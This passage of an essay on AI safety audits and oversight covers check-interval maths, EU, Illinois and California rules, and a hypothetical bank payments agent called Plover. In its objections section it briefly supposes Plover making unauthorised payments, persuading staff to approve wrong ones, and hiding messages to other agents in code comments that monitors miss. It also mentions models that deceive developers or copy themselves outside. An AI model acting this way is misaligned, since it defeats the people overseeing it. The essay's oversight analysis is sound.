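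A simple formula shows how often to check. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the average number of harmful changes per day, and L the loss for each day that a change goes unnoticed. With a check every T days, the average change goes unnoticed for T/2 days, so the total daily cost is c/T + λLT/2. This is lowest when:

T = √(2c / (λL))

In an invented example, a review costs £50,000, and harmful changes happen once a year and each cost £1,000 a day until someone notices. The best interval between reviews is then about 191 days. If changes come four times as often, the interval halves to about 96 days. At the original rate, an automated check that costs £5 should run about every two days. This is why it makes sense to combine a few expensive reviews with many cheap checks. The calculation leaves out harm that is complete before anyone can react.

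Event triggers need careful design too. In its example safety framework, METR suggests brief tests at each doubling of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a training run uses computing power at a steady rate for 120 days, the last three doublings come on days 30, 60 and 120. The longest gap is therefore at the end, when the model is most capable. METR partly covers this gap by also suggesting tests after each phase of post-training, before giving the model new tools or letting new teams use it, and when it shows new abilities on benchmarks.

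### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence. When something changes, people can then trace which parts of the argument it affects instead of starting again.

The bank's safety case for Plover's payments might make three claims: Plover rarely tries to make a payment without authority, the payment system refuses any payment without an approval, and the staff who approve payments notice wrong ones. The June update removes the evidence for the first claim but barely affects the second. Its effect on the third is less clear. If the new version explains its payments more persuasively, staff may approve wrong ones more readily, so the bank should test the staff again with some deliberately wrong requests.

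The EU's rules for general-purpose AI contain a detailed procedure for keeping such an argument current. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer that signs must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, which are effectively validity conditions.

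The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

- one of the stated conditions has occurred;
- the model has had further training, new tools or more computing power;
- people use the model in a materially different way;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
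- better test methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

The last two examples are valuable because they apply even if nobody has changed the model. If the developer deliberately changes the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version to customers. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why.

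The procedure has weaknesses. The developer judges whether its own justification has failed. It only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" for changes that it didn't make deliberately. It can also skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed. The developer would then update the report in response to new attacks only if it noticed them and considered them important.

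A series of small changes can also undermine a safety case. If each of ten updates raises Plover's failure rate by 10%, Northfield might reasonably call each one minor, but together they multiply the rate by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Assessors should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version in the original safety case.

### What the rules require

Illinois is the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more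 than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it and describe the redactions. The audit reviews a past period, rather like an accountant's Type 2 report, although the Act does not specify how much of the year the auditor must test. An audit in early 2028 would have very little to review, because the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. A clean report would mean that the developer had followed its own rules, which may not be strict enough.

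The Act adds some continuing oversight. Large developers must send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But developers supply this information themselves, and the public can't obtain it under the state's freedom of information law. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Most of it requires deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

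The EU Code comes closer to continuing oversight, because signatories must keep their argument up to date between releases. They must normally send the AI Office each updated report within five business days, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The office can therefore see evidence that the public can't. Signing is optional, however, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission could begin to enforce against them on 2 August 2026.

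California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers, and each report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, according to the reporter Richard Ramos. AB 1405 may make audits more trustworthy, but it sets no timetable for them, so by itself it produces neither a point-in-time assessment nor continuing oversight.

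The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work and make sure problems are fixed. The Accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

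The outside assessor's task is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The commitment does not specify how often this must happen or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. A company could therefore fulfil it with a single assessment. The board committee could provide continuing oversight, but from inside the company.

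The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". President Trump has described the current approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

### Objections to continuing oversight

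Permanent access gives more people the chance to leak or steal a developer's secrets, including the model itself. Gomez and colleagues accept that access to technical information improves an audit but increases this risk. Developers can reduce it by keeping the evidence on their premises, as Illinois allows, or by splitting it among several auditors. They can also run a test inside a sealed computing environment, which hides the model from the auditor and the test from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. These measures are enough for narrow checks such as the ones on Plover, but nobody has shown that they would work for the access to a whole company that AAL-3 requires.

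Long engagements also threaten auditors' independence, and the replies to this objection are weaker. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-3 auditors to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. They note that auditors in other fields often set 10% or 15% of annual fees as the limit for one client. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the Accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each. The Illinois Act forbids financial interests between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Scholl's objection to verifiers who compete for developers' business therefore applies to the first compulsory audits too, and will apply until someone other than the developer chooses and pays the auditors.

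Another objection is that monitoring detects only what its designers thought to look for. The bank's software would detect a new tool within a day, but not Plover leaving messages for other agents in its code comments. The usual reply is to test the monitor by planting faults. If it catches 45 out of 50, the bank knows roughly how well it detects those kinds of faults, but nothing about kinds that nobody planted. Periodic reviews by people who are free to examine anything are a better answer, and this is the main reason to keep paying for them when automated checks are so much cheaper. Even so, Brundage and colleagues concede that completely new methods of evasion could defeat an AAL-4 audit. This objection also stands, although open-ended reviews make it less serious.

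Finally, no schedule of checks can catch a sudden change before it happens, but the bank can limit how much damage is possible before the next check. If it caps Plover's payments at £20,000 a day and checks them daily, a sudden fault can cost it about £20,000 in wrong payments. With the same cap and an annual review, the loss could reach £7.3 million. This approach works for harm that builds up gradually and that someone can stop, but not for a stolen model or an agent that copies itself to outside computers, because noticing a day later doesn't undo either.

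Protection against irreversible harm has to be in place before the change, with room for error. The EU Code requires signatories to include a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that underestimated the model, and safeguards that people get around. It doesn't specify a size for the margin, and a large enough jump in capability could exceed any margin a developer chose.
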